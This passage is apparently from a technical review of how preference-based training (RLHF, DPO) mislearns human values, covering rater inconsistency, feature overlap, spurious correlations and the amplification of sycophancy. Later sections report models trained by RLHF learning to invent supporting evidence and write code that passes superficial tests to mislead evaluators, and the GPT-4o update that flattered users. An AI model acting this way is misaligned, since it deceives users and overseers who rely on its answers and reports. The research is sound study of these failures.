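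Naveed and Fain's (2026) results in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* are harder to attribute to one process. They gave one model four sets of instructions: the default, to put accuracy before agreement, to be mildly sycophantic, and to be strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer to factual questions, the accuracy-first version finished with the correct answer 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales. They rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. For satisfaction, they rated the accuracy-first version 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the default.

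These people discussed matters such as a four-day working week, which have no correct answer, and never saw how the versions performed on factual tests, so their ratings don't show that they preferred false answers. Their lower ratings for respect may accurately describe how the accuracy-first version treated them. Their lower trust in it (3.73 against 4.26 for the default) could be a misperception, because it was less likely than the default to abandon a correct answer under pressure. But the instructions changed warmth and tone along with agreement, and Naveed and Fain say that they cannot separate these effects.

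Participants did not rate the strongly sycophantic version significantly higher than the default on respect, satisfaction or trust, even though it took the user's side more often (on 89.5% of questions in one benchmark, against 71.7%). If participants simply liked agreement, the version that agreed more should also have earned higher ratings. Perhaps the default already agreed as much as they wanted, or perhaps they disliked the accuracy-first version because of its manner.

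### Ratings without a settled preference

Explaining a rating as a trade-off assumes that the rater has a fairly stable view of how much each feature matters. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that raters always do. They searched an existing dataset of ratings for people who had scored exactly the same exchange more than once, and found 44 cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 to a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello". Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

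Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. The greeting is a non-attitude because it gives a rater nothing to have a preference about. The answer about West does give the rater something to judge, because its neutrality can seem balanced or evasive. The rater may have noticed a different side of it each time, so each score might reflect a real but different trade-off. We cannot infer from these counts how common either kind is among ratings in general, because the researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency.

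In a second dataset, 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a more technically worded request for much the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret such gaps as preferences constructed from surface wording. They might also be misperceptions, because "manipulating boron levels" may not sound dangerous to a lay reader. Liking technical language would not explain the gaps, since people were asked to score harm.

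In this second dataset, dropping inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of majority verdicts. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half that much, if both halves gave equally many ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency makes the combined ratings too permissive. But severe scoring may partly explain the consistency, because a rater who scores almost every prompt near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The filter may therefore keep severe raters rather than careful ones, in which case the flipped verdicts would not necessarily be closer to what people value.

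Carelessness could also explain the inconsistencies, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that these persist among raters who passed attention checks and depend on the wording and content of the prompts. They leave open whether filtering by consistency would produce a better reward model.

### Beliefs about what an agent will do next

Sometimes the quality that matters lies outside the outcome. Suppose a rater compares two clips of a self-driving car that will learn from the rater's choice. In one clip the car takes a short road along a cliff, and in the other it takes a longer road inland. It arrives safely in both. The cliff road is better if the car can repeat the drive perfectly, but much worse if the car will sometimes swerve.

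Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, build this into the model of how people choose. Leaving out the discount on later steps, their formula is

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(α · [sum of A over clip 1 − sum of A over clip 2]),

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model and α sets how decisively the rater chooses. A is the advantage of each action, meaning how much better it is than what the agent would do on average from the same position. An earlier model calculated A for an agent that always acts optimally afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues calculate it for the agent that the rater imagines. Two raters with the same values can then choose different clips because they expect different driving.

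They also prove that if the rater's estimate of the long-run value of one action is off by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected reward, where γ is the discount factor for each later step. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 reduces expected reward by at most 10. The proof assumes noiseless ratings and an agent that obeys all of them.

Dandekar and colleagues simulated a grid with a goal and a cliff, and generated ratings from different beliefs about how often the agent would move at random. When the agent made no random moves, ratings based on the correct belief led to an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 for ratings that assumed a randomness of 0.5. When the agent's randomness was 0.5, the correct belief again led to the highest average return, −7.36, compared with −8.45 for ratings that assumed no random moves. But when the randomness was 0.1, the correct belief led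 to a return of only 1.47, compared with 3.11 for ratings that assumed no random moves.

One experiment tested whether people's beliefs affect their ratings. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one, all of them legal. The analysis covered 46 people per group and included only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious drives more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and the group without a video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

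A general liking for cautious driving can't explain the difference, because people were randomly assigned to the videos and all groups rated the same kind of clips. Those who saw the crash also wrote less favourably about the car's skills, so the video changed their beliefs. It may have changed their preferences too, since watching a crash could make anyone care more about safety, whatever they think of the car. If only beliefs changed, accurate information about the car would correct the ratings, but a rater who now cared more about safety might still choose the slow road for a car that never swerves.

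## What comparisons can reveal when features rarely come apart

Suppose raters see every feature of an answer accurately, weigh each feature the same way every time, and choose at the rates the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Even then, their choices may not reveal which features they care about.

Let the reward of an answer be

r = a · quality + b · length,

where a and b are weights that a developer wants to learn. In every pair the developer has collected, the better answer is also the longer one, by one unit on each scale. Its reward is higher by a + b, so if raters choose it 73% of the time, a + b must be 1. Raters with very different values can produce this result:

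| Weights (a, b) | How often raters choose an answer that is one unit better and one unit longer | How often they choose an answer that is one unit worse and one unit longer |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 73% | 27% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 73% | 50% |
| (0, 1) | 73% | 73% |

The range of possible values is even wider. Raters with weights of (2, −1), who dislike length, would also choose the better, longer answer 73% of the time, but they would choose the worse, longer one only 5% of the time. A million more pairs in which the better answer is also longer would give the developer a more precise estimate of the 73%, but no information about how often raters choose a worse, longer answer.

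Real models can also agree on familiar data and disagree elsewhere. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes three models that answered questions about images almost identically in training and validation while relying on different visual clues. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), 25 reward models performed about equally well on data like their training data but diverged on other data. Models with different pretraining seeds (random starting points for the underlying language model) agreed less on how to rank new responses than models that shared a seed. The paper concludes that the ratings did not settle how to score such responses. It does not trace the disagreements to particular features, so some may come from ordinary estimation error.

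### Conditions for learning from choices

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the problem as one of cause and effect. In a drug trial, each patient has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without, and researchers observe only one of them. Here, the treatment is a prompt with two answers, and the outcome is the rater's choice. Each rater has a potential choice for every possible pair, but the data contain only their choices for the pairs they saw. A developer wants to predict the missing choices, such as what the rater would have chosen if one answer had been shorter but otherwise the same.

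One of the framework's assumptions is consistency, which means that the recorded choice is the one this rater would make for this prompt and pair. Consistency fails if the choice also depends on something unrecorded, such as which answer came first, because the rater then has no single potential choice for the pair.

The assumption of no confounding is that the texts raters see are unrelated to what they would choose. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon and like them. Because other users ask simpler questions, most ratings of jargon come from experts, who like it, and a reward model may wrongly predict that everyone does. A developer who knows which users are experts can analyse the groups separately, but then needs each group to have rated the full range of answers.

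The framework also requires overlap. If this applied to the texts themselves, every possible prompt and pair of answers would need some chance of appearing in the data, which is impossible in practice for natural language. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore apply it to features of the texts. They assume latent sufficiency, meaning that some list of features captures everything in the text that affects the reward, and latent overlap, meaning that every combination of those features can appear. If both hold along with the first two assumptions, a developer can predict which answer raters would choose in a new pair from their choices in earlier pairs with the same features.

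If sufficiency fails because the list leaves out a feature that raters care about, the weights on the features that accompany it include some of its effect. If overlap fails because two features always occur together, the developer again knows only the sum of their weights.

The combinations must include features of the prompt, because these can change how valuable an answer's features are. The best length for a summary is shorter than the best length for a story, so the developer needs short and long examples of both summaries and stories.

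With enough overlap, a developer can also estimate the average effect of a single feature. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt a measure of how often raters choose the answer with the feature when two answers differ only in that feature, averaged over the settings of the other features. The analyst must choose how to weight these settings. For the reader who valued detail in correct answers but not in wrong ones, the weights determine whether detail appears to help or harm.

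### Filling a gap with a formula

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar illustrate limited overlap with answers that are both complete and succinct, which are rare in practice. A dataset with no such answers may still contain complete long answers, incomplete long ones, and incomplete succinct ones.

A developer who assumes that the effects of length and completeness add together can separate them with three answers: one short and incomplete, one long and incomplete, and one long and complete. Comparing the two incomplete answers gives the effect of length, and comparing the two long answers gives the effect of completeness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that their assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and assuming additive effects is one way to do without full overlap.

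The drawback is that the value of the missing combination now comes from the additive formula rather than from any rating. The same reader valued a correct, detailed answer at 5, a wrong, detailed one at −2 and a wrong, terse one at 0. If correct, terse answers never appear in the data, the formula gives them a value of 5 + 0 − (−2) = 7, but the reader values them at 3. A reward model built on the formula would score correct, terse answers above correct, detailed ones, contrary to the reader's preference, and the data would contain no evidence of the error.

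### Scarcity and impossibility

Most features that usually go together occasionally diverge. Suppose the developer in the opening example finds some pairs in which the longer answer is worse. Raters who care only about quality would choose the longer answer in 27% of these pairs, and raters who weight quality and length equally would choose it in 50%. About 35 ratings of such pairs are usually enough to distinguish the two kinds of rater. The developer needs about 350 ratings in total if one pair in ten is of this kind, and about 35,000 if one in a thousand is. If no such pairs ever appear, more data from the same source won't help.

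Separating the effects of features gets harder as the number of features grows. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026), a paper on causal inference in general, explains that each part of a treatment can vary widely on its own while the combinations occupy only a narrow region. Changing one part then produces a combination that the data do not contain. The more correlated the parts are, the smaller the change needed to leave that region. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, so in practice every reward model has to rely on assumptions about combinations missing from its data.

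Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect of scarcity with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model scored answers from 0 to 5 on several qualities. They defined the reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. They used this formula to pick the preferred answer in each pair, which removed rater error from the experiment. They then built four training sets of 15,000 pairs that differed in how strongly the difference in truthfulness between two answers correlated with the difference in instruction-following.

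The reward models received a language model's numerical representation of each text, not the scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested them on new pairs with the same correlation as in training, and on reversed pairs, in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on familiar pairs | Accuracy on reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
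| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Across the table, accuracy on reversed pairs falls by 6.7 points, to a level not far above the 50% expected from guessing. On familiar pairs it falls by only 1.7 points, so a developer who tested only on those might conclude that the correlation hardly matters. The correlation explains only part of the difference between the columns. Even without it, accuracy was 4.8 points lower on reversed pairs, probably because the two qualities partly cancel in such pairs and leave a smaller difference to detect. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so reward models trained on the full dataset would roughly match the third row.

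Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that overlap held in all four training sets, so with unlimited data a model could learn the right reward. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the two qualities favour different answers in a share of pairs equal to

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π,

where ρ is the correlation. That is half of all pairs at a correlation of 0, 28% at 0.63 and 14% at 0.9. Even the most correlated training set should therefore have contained around 2,000 pairs in which the qualities disagreed. If the models had been able to read the two scores directly, so many error-free choices should have been ample for finding two weights. The harder task was probably to work out from the text what truthfulness and instruction-following are when one nearly always accompanies the other. Because all the training sets were the same size, the experiment does not tell us how much extra data would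 make up for a given correlation.

A developer with a list of candidate features can look for ambiguities in advance. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) cites recent work in which robots used statistical patterns in what people had taught them to detect which features the teaching left ambiguous. This does not help with features missing from the list.

### When raters' goals match their prompts

In their second case study, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar examined confounding between a rater's goal and the type of prompt. They used a version of HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which some raters judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. In the original data, the helpfulness raters' prompts mostly ask for assistance, while the harmlessness raters' prompts try to provoke harmful behaviour. Other researchers had added synthetic labels for how each group would have judged the other's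 conversations. These labels let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary how often a rater's goal matched the type of prompt, from 50% of the time (no confounding) to 100% (as in the original data).

They trained three reward models on 30,000 examples at each level. The base model received the rater's goal as an extra input. The multi-head model built one representation of the text and passed it to one of two output layers, one for each goal. The adversarial model added a network that predicted the goal from that representation, and training adjusted the representation to make that prediction harder. The aim was to stop the reward model from using prompt type as a substitute for the features raters cared about.

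The test that matters here is on mismatched examples, such as a helpfulness rater judging an answer to a harmful prompt:

| Goal matched prompt type in training | Base | Multi-head | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversarial network improved on the multi-head model by 0.8 points when there was no confounding, and by 2.7 and 2.6 points when goals matched prompts 80% and 90% of the time. Its design made better use of the few mismatched examples in training. At 100% there were no mismatched examples to learn from, so the improvement vanished and all three models did little better than guessing. Yet on matched examples from the same data, the adversarial model was right 68.4% of the time, its best result at any level of confounding.

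Even when overlap holds, the adversarial method may remove information the reward model needs. It trains the representation to hide the prompt type, but whether a prompt asks for something harmful often affects which answer is better. The gains in the table suggest that any such loss did little harm here. A more serious practical limit is that all three models received each rater's goal as an input, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that developers usually cannot observe that goal.

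### When raters are wrong but their beliefs are known

Mistaken raters can still provide useful information if the developer knows what they believed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, discuss an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but evaluators approved because they thought it was grasping the ball. A developer who knew this could take the approval as evidence that people value grasping, and could then reward the robot for actually grasping the ball. Similarly, if a rater believes that answer B gives the right dose and chooses it, the choice is evidence that the rater values correct doses.

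Lang and Forré assume that a rater's score for an outcome is the sum of its features as the rater perceives them, each multiplied by a weight. The outcome's true value uses the same weights but the actual features. They prove that, if the developer knows the actual and perceived features, the scores determine the true value of every outcome when the actual features of any possible outcome can be written as a weighted sum of the perceived features of the rated ones. This condition holds if the combinations of features that raters believe they have seen are varied enough to cover the combinations that can occur.

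They illustrate this with a child, Alice, who scores four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

We can work out from stories 2 and 4 that non-linear telling is worth 2 and moral lessons are worth −1. Story 1 then gives −2 for rule-breaking, and story 3 gives 1 for scariness. Four of the many possible combinations are enough because the theorem, like the additive developer above, assumes that the values of features add up. Background knowledge can replace a story. For example, if we knew that children's weights for scariness and moral lessons were always opposite, we wouldn't need story 3.

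Alice gives scores, however, while most raters of language models only choose. Lang and Forré note that choices determine these values only up to an added constant, which can matter a lot. Weights of 1, 5, 4 and −7 would lower all four of Alice's scores by 3, so she would make the same choices between the stories, but she would like rule-breaking instead of disliking it. Comparing these stories with a fifth that contains only a moral lesson would show which set of weights is right, because the two sets imply different rankings for it.

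The weight on a feature is again ambiguous when raters never perceive that feature. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator scores four pieces of code without noticing that one has a security vulnerability. Because the evaluator sees no vulnerabilities, the scores are compatible with any weight on them, including a positive weight that would reward them. Adding a fifth piece of code in which the evaluator does spot a vulnerability determines the weight, even though the evaluator still misses the first one.

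The theorem also implies a problem when raters judge correctness by confidence. A developer might collect answers with all four combinations of right or wrong dose and confident or hesitant tone. If raters take every confident answer to be correct and every hesitant one to be wrong, they perceive only two of those combinations. The developer can then learn the sum of the two features' weights but not how that sum is split between them, even though the features vary freely in the answers themselves.

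The hard part is knowing what raters believe. Lang and Forré suggest taking both the actual and the perceived features from the internal representations of a capable AI model. They would approximate what a rater perceives by prompting that model to think like a typical human evaluator or by using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call these ideas preliminary and have not tested them.

### When beliefs and attention are unknown

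A developer who knows neither the facts nor how the rater perceives them cannot detect some of the rater's errors from choices alone. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a person who repeatedly picks among options and learns from the results. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, but the person mistakes 40% of its failures for successes. The person perceives a 70% success rate and behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose option really succeeds 70% of the time, so an observer who sees only the choices can never tell the two people apart.

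If the person discounts only failures that contradict strong expectations, the observer can do better by intervening to make an option fail repeatedly. After enough failures in a row, an unbiased person abandons the option, but the biased person keeps choosing it. The same test can fail if the bias is fixed. Developers of language models are often in a better position than this observer because they can check some answers themselves.

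Attention causes a similar problem in the comparisons used to train reward models. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with

P(A over B) = σ(η + β · Δ),

where Δ is the difference in value that the rater would find after careful thought, β is how much attention the rater pays to it, and η covers defaults such as a habit of picking the first answer. Raters who are paying full attention (β = 1) and see a difference of 0.2 choose the better answer 55% of the time. So do raters who pay a tenth of that attention to a difference of 2. A vote close to 50–50 may therefore mean that two doses are equally good, or that one is dangerous and few raters noticed. Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate value, attention and defaults without further assumptions. Even when β is known, halving it roughly quadruples the number of ratings needed to find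 out which answer is better.

Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking even when the majority picks the better answer in every pair. Following one of Xing's examples, suppose answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. A's advantages are hard to see, so it gets only 52.5% of the vote against B and against C. B's advantage over C is obvious, so B gets 62%. If each pair gets the same number of votes, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards are about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C. The reward model ranks B first, although most raters who compared A and B correctly preferred A.

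Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. The margins between models did not add up as they would if each model had a single score, and the mismatch was larger than chance would explain. Uneven attention would produce this pattern, but it could also arise if voters disagree about what makes an answer good, or if different pairs of models received different kinds of prompts. In a separate set of visual judgements, Xing found that response times gave information about the size of the difference that individual choices did not.

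## How training turns an unwanted feature into something the model pursues

A model can learn to favour length even if its raters cared only about quality and saw good answers of every length. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses how DPO causes this.

The analysis covers log-linear policies, in which the probability of a response is proportional to exp(θ · φ). The response's score, θ · φ, is the sum of its features φ weighted by θ. For these policies, DPO amounts to logistic regression, which estimates how much a difference in each feature changes the odds that a response is preferred.

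Two sets of averages over the training pairs determine the weights:

- μ is the average difference in each feature between the winner and the loser.
- Σ is a table of the average products of those differences. Its diagonal contains the average squared difference in each feature, and its other entries measure how far differences in two features go together.

The margin of a pair is β times the gap that the change in weights creates between the winner's score and the loser's. If margins are small, DPO moves the weights from their starting values by about

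(2/β) · Σ⁻¹μ.

Moya and colleagues assume that accompaniments do not affect anyone's preferences, that margins are small, and that Σ is invertible, which means that no feature difference is an exact combination of the others. They prove that if either of two conditions holds, the accompaniment "generically" gets some weight, meaning that it does so for all but a vanishingly small share of the possible values of μ and Σ. The first condition is mean spurious bias, where winners have more (or less) of the accompaniment than losers on average. The second is correlation leakage, where differences in the accompaniment correlate with differences in the wanted quality.

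### A worked example

Suppose the wanted quality is correctness, the accompaniment is length, and Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. The weights c for correctness and l for length then solve two equations:

2c + l = (2/β) · (winners' average lead in correctness)

c + 2l = (2/β) · (winners' average lead in length)

If winners lead by 1 in correctness and 0.5 in length, so that μ = (1, 0.5), the solution is c = 1/β and l = 0. Length gets no weight, even though winners are longer and length correlates with correctness. If the lead in length is 0.8 instead, the weights are (0.8, 0.4)/β, and two extra units of length make up for losing one unit of correctness.

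Under this Σ, a response that leads by 1 in correctness usually leads by 0.5 in length. Winners that lead by 1 in correctness should therefore be 0.5 longer even if nobody cares about length, and DPO gives length credit only for any lead beyond that 0.5.

In this example, the correlation between correctness and length lowers the weight on length, although the name "leakage" suggests that correctness passes some of its weight to length. If winners and losers had the same average length, with μ = (1, 0), length would get a weight of −0.67/β and the model would learn to avoid it. Mean bias raises the weight on length, so length gets zero weight only when mean bias and leakage cancel exactly.

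These leads are too large for the approximation to be accurate. Dividing them by ten makes the margins small enough and divides the weights by ten, so their ratio stays the same.

### Why ideal raters are the exception

The theorem seems to contradict a standard result in statistics. With enough pairs, logistic regression recovers the raters' true weights if the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, their reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the data have full overlap. Under these conditions, a model trained on ratings from people who ignore length should give length no weight.

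When margins are small, Bradley-Terry raters with weights w produce μ = ½Σw. Raters who weight correctness at 1 and length at 0 therefore produce μ = (1, 0.5), exactly the case where the two effects cancel. The theorem treats this case as an exception because it lets μ and Σ vary independently, whereas in the Bradley-Terry model μ depends on Σ. Moya and colleagues say their theory does not require raters to follow that model.

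The assumptions differ in how raters' choices depend on the size of the difference in quality. Bradley-Terry raters choose the better answer more reliably when it is much better. Hypothetical raters could instead ignore length but pick the better answer 55% of the time, however much better it is. Suppose half the pairs they compare differ by 1 unit of quality and half by 5. In both halves, the better answer is equally likely to be 3 units longer or 1 unit shorter.

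For these raters, DPO gives length a third of the weight it gives quality. The raters prefer the better answer equally strongly whether the difference in quality is 1 or 5, while a formula based on quality alone would predict a much stronger preference at 5. Including length improves the fit because the better answer is longer by the same amount on average in both cases. More pairs from these raters would not correct this wrong weight.

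We cannot tell from the averages alone where a weight on length came from. In the first example, Bradley-Terry raters who give length half the weight of correctness would produce μ = (1, 0.8). DPO would then be reproducing their ratings accurately, and if those raters do not really value length, the error is the rater's divergence. If the raters ignored length but did not follow the Bradley-Terry model, the same weight would be the model's divergence.

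Even with ideal raters, the model may still give weight to length if training stops early. DPO's first step moves the weights in the direction of μ, so with μ = (1, 0.5) length initially gains half as much weight as correctness. Further training slowly removes that weight, but when correctness has reached about 79% of its final weight, length still has a fifth as much weight as correctness. A penalty on large weights can have a similar effect, because the penalty is smaller when weight is spread across correlated features than when it is all on one.

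Moya and colleagues simulated Bradley-Terry raters who ignored the accompaniments. The weights on the accompaniments rose above the predicted level, then drifted down, but were still above it after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute this to margins that had grown too large for their approximation. The slow removal of early weight may also have contributed.

### Why more data may not help

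Moya and colleagues divide a trained model's loss in use into two parts. The estimation error comes from the limited number of training pairs, n, and their bound on it shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The shift error comes from differences between the responses in training and those in use, and it would remain even with unlimited training data from the same source. The proof assumes bounded features and weights, small margins, and pairs in use that are not too different from the training pairs.

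In the example with weights (0.8, 0.4)/β, the average training margin is 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.12. If better answers are 0.8 units shorter than worse ones once the model is in use, the average margin falls to 0.48. If they are still 0.8 units longer, the weight on length does no harm, and testing on similar data will not expose it.

Whether more data helps depends on what weights unlimited data would produce. If length would get zero weight, as it would with Bradley-Terry raters who ignore length, more data helps by removing chance correlations.

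Moya and colleagues also tested neural networks, which received a scrambled mixture of the features. When the experimenters reversed the correlation between quality and the accompaniments, a network trained on 2,000 pairs picked the better option only about 25% of the time, and one trained on 128,000 pairs did no better. The simulated raters followed the Bradley-Terry model, but the features meant to convey quality were noisy, while one accompaniment tracked quality almost perfectly, so the network could predict the ratings better by using the accompaniment. In real text, too, a confident tone may be easier to detect than a correct dose.

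Researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on 5,000 comparisons of invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities determined which hotel was better, and the labels were always right. Irrelevant details such as building age, lobby size and number of employees correlated almost perfectly with quality in training. The model chose the better hotel 92% of the time on similar data, 74% when the irrelevant details no longer correlated with quality, and 64% when the correlation was reversed. Adding ties with random labels to the training data raised the last figure to 87%.

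These results show that error-free labels are not enough to keep a model from pursuing an unwanted feature, but they don't measure how large the problem is in ordinary preference data, where unwanted features seldom match quality so closely. In another of the paper's demonstrations, the unwanted feature and one of the wanted features always differed together, so the data lacked overlap.

### How optimisation exaggerates a small weight

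A modest weight on length can have a large effect once a policy is trained to score well. Suppose each extra unit of length adds 0.4 to the reward, and the starting model's lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 unit. If β = 0.1 and nothing else affects the reward, the best policy's responses average 0.4/0.1 = 4 units longer than the starting model's. The starting model would write a response at least that long only about once in 30,000 attempts.

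If the rated responses came from the starting model, raters almost never saw answers of that length. They may have liked a little extra detail but would dislike an answer several times as long. The reward model has no ratings to correct it there, so it keeps adding 0.4 for every unit.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact condition for this kind of change. Let p be the share of the starting model's responses that have an unwanted feature, such as agreement with a user's false belief. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over those responses, and m₀ the average over the others. After optimisation, the new share is

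p · m₁ / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀).

The share rises if m₁ is larger than m₀. When the penalty β is large, this nearly always means that responses with the feature have a higher average reward than those without it. When β is small, a few responses with very high rewards can matter more than the average.

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief half the time. Every correction earns a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing responses earn 0, but one in ten is charming enough to earn 3, so agreement earns 0.3 on average. With a penalty weight of β = 2, optimisation reduces the share of agreeing responses from 50% to 45%. With β = 0.5, it increases the share to 85%. A developer who tested only the heavier penalty would wrongly conclude that the reward discourages agreement.

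The same reversal can occur without further training when a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. In this example, agreement falls to 23% when the developer keeps the best of 4 responses, then rises to 56% with the best of 16 and 96% with the best of 64.

Shapira and colleagues also say that if a starting model is confident in its own knowledge, and so almost never agrees with a false belief, there is almost no agreement to amplify. Strong optimisation can still make agreement common. If the reward for agreement is always 1 higher than for correction and β = 0.1, a model that agreed once in 1,000 times before training will agree about 96% of the time afterwards.

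In the experiments, reward models often favoured agreement, and optimisation changed behaviour in every configuration tested. The preference for agreement was already in the reward before optimisation.

### Length and persuasion in early studies

Early evidence of amplification came from research on response length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) found that, across three RLHF settings, most of the increase in reward came from longer responses. Training models with a reward that measured only length reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF had made over the starting models.

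They traced the problem mainly to reward models, which had learned from the data that people tended to prefer longer answers. But they measured improvement largely with language models simulating human raters, and these models may also have favoured length. The result therefore does not show that longer answers were nearly as useful to people as answers from ordinary RLHF.

Some unwanted features, such as padding, are easy to notice, but others make errors harder to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between three and ten minutes to judge either computer programs or answers to questions about long passages. RLHF made the models better at convincing these people that the models' work was correct, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong work rose by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for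 the programs.

The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to try but failed more thorough ones, though no developer had asked for deception. If a rater approves a wrong answer because its evidence looks good, training rewards convincing-looking evidence along with whatever is correct in the answer. The approval rates come from people working under time limits, who might have caught many of the errors with more time or better tools.

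### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

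Before the release, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The difference between what raters approved and what they valued probably mattered here, because people who enjoy agreement may give it a thumbs-up even when they would rather have accurate advice. The trial could not easily reveal this problem because it relied on much the same short-term approval as the new reward. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes.

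### Sycophancy from neutral data

A model can also become more sycophantic when nobody has rewarded agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user objected. They used 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study had answered correctly, and 11 objections of varying force. OLMo-3-7B, an open model, dropped its correct answer 12% of the time before direct preference optimization (DPO) and 32% of the time afterwards.

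Few exchanges in the preference data could have rewarded a model for abandoning a right answer. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 examples. None of those 11 rewarded a model for doing so.

About half of the pairs were made without judging individual responses. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every winner, and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every loser, on the assumption that the large model's answers would usually be better. But the large model was also 22.5 times as likely to give in to a user's objection. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the winners and losers, the rate fell to 0.6%.

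The swap is strong evidence that the direction of the preference caused the change, because the prompts and responses were the same in both cases. Blank and colleagues then trained on responses from 15 pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the sycophancy rates of the two models in each pair accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. That ratio may partly reflect a difference in size or ability, since larger models were often more sycophantic.

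The mathematics of DPO explains why the contrast between the models matters so much. If one model writes every winner and another every loser, the reward that best explains the labels for a response y is

r(y) = log(p_winner(y) / p_loser(y)),

where each p is the probability that the model in question would write y. If training reached the best policy for this reward, it would multiply the starting probability of y by that ratio raised to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1, a response that the large model is twice as likely to write as the small one would become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely before rescaling. The trained model thus learns an exaggerated version of the difference between the two models.

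Training the model only to imitate the preferred responses raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Six other methods that contrast preferred responses with rejected ones raised it at least as much as DPO.

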